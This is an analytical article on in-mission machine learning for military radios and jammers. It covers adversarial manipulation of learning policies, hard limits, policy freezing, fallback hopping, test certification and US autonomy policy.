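| Air Force engineers, new schedule | Three hours | A goal set out in 2023 |
| BLADE jammer | Minutes | The company's account of its tests |
| Radar that models the jammer's rule | One or two seconds | Simulation against fixed rules |

Cutting adaptation time from three months to three hours would make it about 700 times faster, and engineers could still test each update before use. Learning during the mission would save a further few hours or minutes but leave no time for that test.

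### The same radio, frozen and learning

Random frequency hopping is meant to make a radio unpredictable to the enemy. A radio that keeps learning may also become unpredictable to its owner, and this second kind of unpredictability has no military value in itself.

Suppose a link has four equally good channels, and its transmissions on channel 4 can disturb a friendly unit that also uses that channel. If the link's policy is frozen and picks each channel with probability ¼, nobody can predict its next hop, but its owner can predict that it will use channel 4 in about 250 of every 1,000 slots. The chance that it does so more than 300 times is less than one in 5,000. An enemy can't change these figures, because nothing it does affects the policy.

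Now let the same link start from the same policy but update it by the multiplicative-weights rule, with a learning rate of 0.1. Assume that it can detect jamming on all four channels. For 90 slots, the enemy strikes channels 1, 2 and 3 in turn and leaves channel 4 alone. Each of the first three channels then has 30 losses on its record, so its weight has shrunk by a factor of e⁻³, or about 0.05. The share of slots that the link spends on channel 4 has become

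1 / (1 + 3e⁻³) = 87 percent

The enemy then jams channel 4 for 30 slots. Every channel now has 30 losses, so the link again uses each one a quarter of the time, and the enemy can start again.

| Average over the 120 slots | Frozen link | Learning link |
|---|---|---|
| Slots that the jammer hits | 25% | 26% |
| Slots that the link spends on channel 4 | 25% | 58% |

The learning link has lost almost none of its reward. This agrees with the theory that an informed opponent can gain only a limited amount from a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. But the limit applies only to what the reward measures, which here excludes any effect on the friendly unit. The enemy has used the link to more than double the interference on channel 4, and an owner who monitored only the link's throughput would not notice.

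The enemy could do this because it supplied the training data. BLADE and ARC are exposed to the same risk more directly, since both estimate how well their jamming works from the enemy's visible reaction. A radar crew that knew this could react strongly to harmless jamming and hide the effects of harmful jamming, and the jammer would learn to use the harmless kind.

### Limits that hold whatever the radio learns

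The owner can restore some predictability by limiting what the learned policy may do. For example, software outside the learning system could cap the link's probability of using any one channel at 30 percent.

| Policy | Success against a jammer that never leaves channel 1 | Worst possible success rate in a slot | Highest possible use of channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, equal shares | 75% | 75% | 25% |
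| Learning, no channel above 30% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Learning without a limit | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% |

The limit reduces what the link can gain from a jammer that chooses its actions poorly, but it lets the owner state the worst case for the link and for the friendly unit without knowing what the link will learn. Testers then have to verify only that the limit works, which is much easier than predicting the learned policy.

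The same approach suits permitted frequencies and maximum power. For instance, an owner can bar a learning radio or jammer from emergency channels with a filter or code that the learning system cannot alter. A penalty in the reward is weaker protection, because the learner will break the rule whenever the gain outweighs the penalty. However, hard limits also prevent a radio from switching to a forbidden channel when the enemy jams every permitted one, so somebody needs the authority to widen the limits during a mission.

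Interference with friendly users is already a problem for systems whose operators choose when to transmit. Ukraine's Lima system broadcasts false navigation signals to mislead Russian missiles and drones, but it sometimes disrupts Ukrainian drones as well, according to VnExpress' *'Cuộc chiến vô hình' tại Ukraine thay đổi tư duy quân sự* (2026). MacDonald and Nikolaienko describe an incident in which phone navigation apps in Kyiv showed their users as being in Peru. The officers who run Lima accept such side effects because they consider the system effective, and they can warn their own side before switching it on. They would know less about whom to warn if the jammer chose and kept changing its own frequencies.

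A commander can also control a radio by freezing its policy updates. The radio could learn while far from friendly forces and stop when it comes near them, or return to a saved version of its policy if the current one behaves strangely. Freezing also keeps the transmitter and receiver on the same policy. If they share a secret, they can draw the same random number in each slot and use it to pick the same channel, but only if their policies match. Suppose there are four channels, and the transmitter now uses channel 1 in 40 percent of slots and the others in 20 percent each, while the receiver still gives each channel 25 percent. If both divide the range of random numbers among the channels in order, they will tune to different channels in 30 percent of slots. To prevent this without freezing, the radios have to send policy updates over the link that the enemy is jamming.

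A fixed hopping scheme can serve as a fallback. With ten equal channels and a jammer that can block one of them, random hopping succeeds 90 percent of the time. The link could therefore switch to random hopping whenever it counts fewer than 170 successes in the last 200 slots. A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would fall below 170 by chance in about 1 percent of such windows, while one that succeeds 75 percent of the time would almost always do so. A false alarm does little harm, because the fallback is nearly as good. But the fallback has to suit the conditions, and random hopping over all sixteen channels would have been useless in the 2020 contest, where only two were good at any moment.

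### What a test can certify

Test results for a frozen policy apply to every copy in the field until someone replaces the policy. A policy that keeps changing may differ from the tested version within minutes of the first engagement, so Haigh argues that testers should validate the learning process rather than the model it has produced so far. They should measure how quickly the system learns, how much data it needs, how it handles surprises and noisy data, whether it can judge its own confidence, and how its performance changes over time.

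Most of these measurements describe how well a system learns from data that nobody has manipulated. In the field, it must also learn safely from data an enemy has chosen, so the test needs freshly trained attackers that can influence what it learns. In the four-channel example, an attacker rewarded only for jamming the link would have found almost nothing to exploit. Testers would also need some attackers rewarded for harming the friendly unit and others rewarded for pushing the system against its limits.

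Such tests require many simulated engagements in which both sides react realistically. DARPA is sponsoring the Digital Radio Frequency Battlespace Emulator, which could help. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, it creates a virtual radio environment in which several radars and electronic warfare systems can interact with delays of only microseconds.

US policy has been more permissive about autonomous jamming than about autonomous lethal force. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2012 version exempted systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. The January 2023 revision kept an exemption for such force. The department can rewrite its directives without Congress,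 so these provisions may have changed since then.

Systems exempt from senior review must still be tested. The directive has also called for new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Applied strictly, that rule would require constant retesting of a jammer that updates itself every few seconds. One solution would be to treat the learning process and its limits as the tested system, as Haigh proposes, so that only a change to either would require a new test. A radio that only protects its own messages is not a weapon, so the directive would hardly apply to it.

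### The argument over learning during the mission

Haigh argues for learning in the field because engagements now move too fast and involve too many settings for engineers to prepare every response. Traditional methods also can't handle a transmitter that nobody has seen before. Unfamiliar signals are normal in electronic warfare, and a rare radar mode may be lethal before the system has observed it several times. The equipment may also have no connection to engineers, which would make even a three-hour update impossible.

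One reply is that the published learners are too slow for the emergencies that Haigh describes, because they need thousands of observations and the system has to respond correctly after one. Haigh accepts that deep networks cannot learn from a single example in the field. She proposes combining data with what engineers already know, which is how the 2026 radar learned about every pattern from a single pulse. She also suggests training a deep network before the mission, freezing nearly all of it, and retraining only the final layer or another small, fast model in the field.

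Partial freezing speeds up learning and protects the frozen layers from catastrophic forgetting. However, the final layer determines which action the system takes, so an enemy that can influence this layer may still steer the system towards a bad choice. The system therefore needs outside limits even if only a tiny part of it is learning.

The argument for limiting learning in the field is that it gives the enemy another way to attack. The learning jammer of 2020 blocked the radio's transmissions, but it did part of its damage by disrupting the radio's observations and learning. A radio with frozen weights would still have received misleading observations, but they could not have made its policy worse.

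Advocates of learning can answer that a frozen system stays the same while the enemy learns to defeat it. The drones that turned back when they lost their signal had a fixed response, and soldiers who discovered it could use it against every drone with the same programming. An enemy can also train against a captured copy of a frozen system. An equilibrium policy would withstand this, but nobody knows how to calculate one for equipment with 1,000 settings.

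A radio that keeps the same policy throughout a mission can still receive a new one afterwards, once engineers have tested it against the latest recordings. It can also carry several tested policies and switch among them, which requires it to recognise the enemy's behaviour quickly but not to learn anything new. The radio is still exposed in the hours before an update, especially when the enemy does something that none of its policies can handle. How serious this is depends on how often an enemy changes its behaviour within a single mission, which public accounts from Ukraine do not establish.

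Haigh recommends taking small steps towards fully learning systems. On the evidence so far, a link that chooses among permitted channels is a sensible place to start, because limits can contain its mistakes and it has a safe scheme to fall back on. A jammer that operates near friendly forces is a poor place to start, because its only fallback is to stop transmitting, its mistakes affect other people's equipment, and it has to judge its success from signals that the enemy controls.
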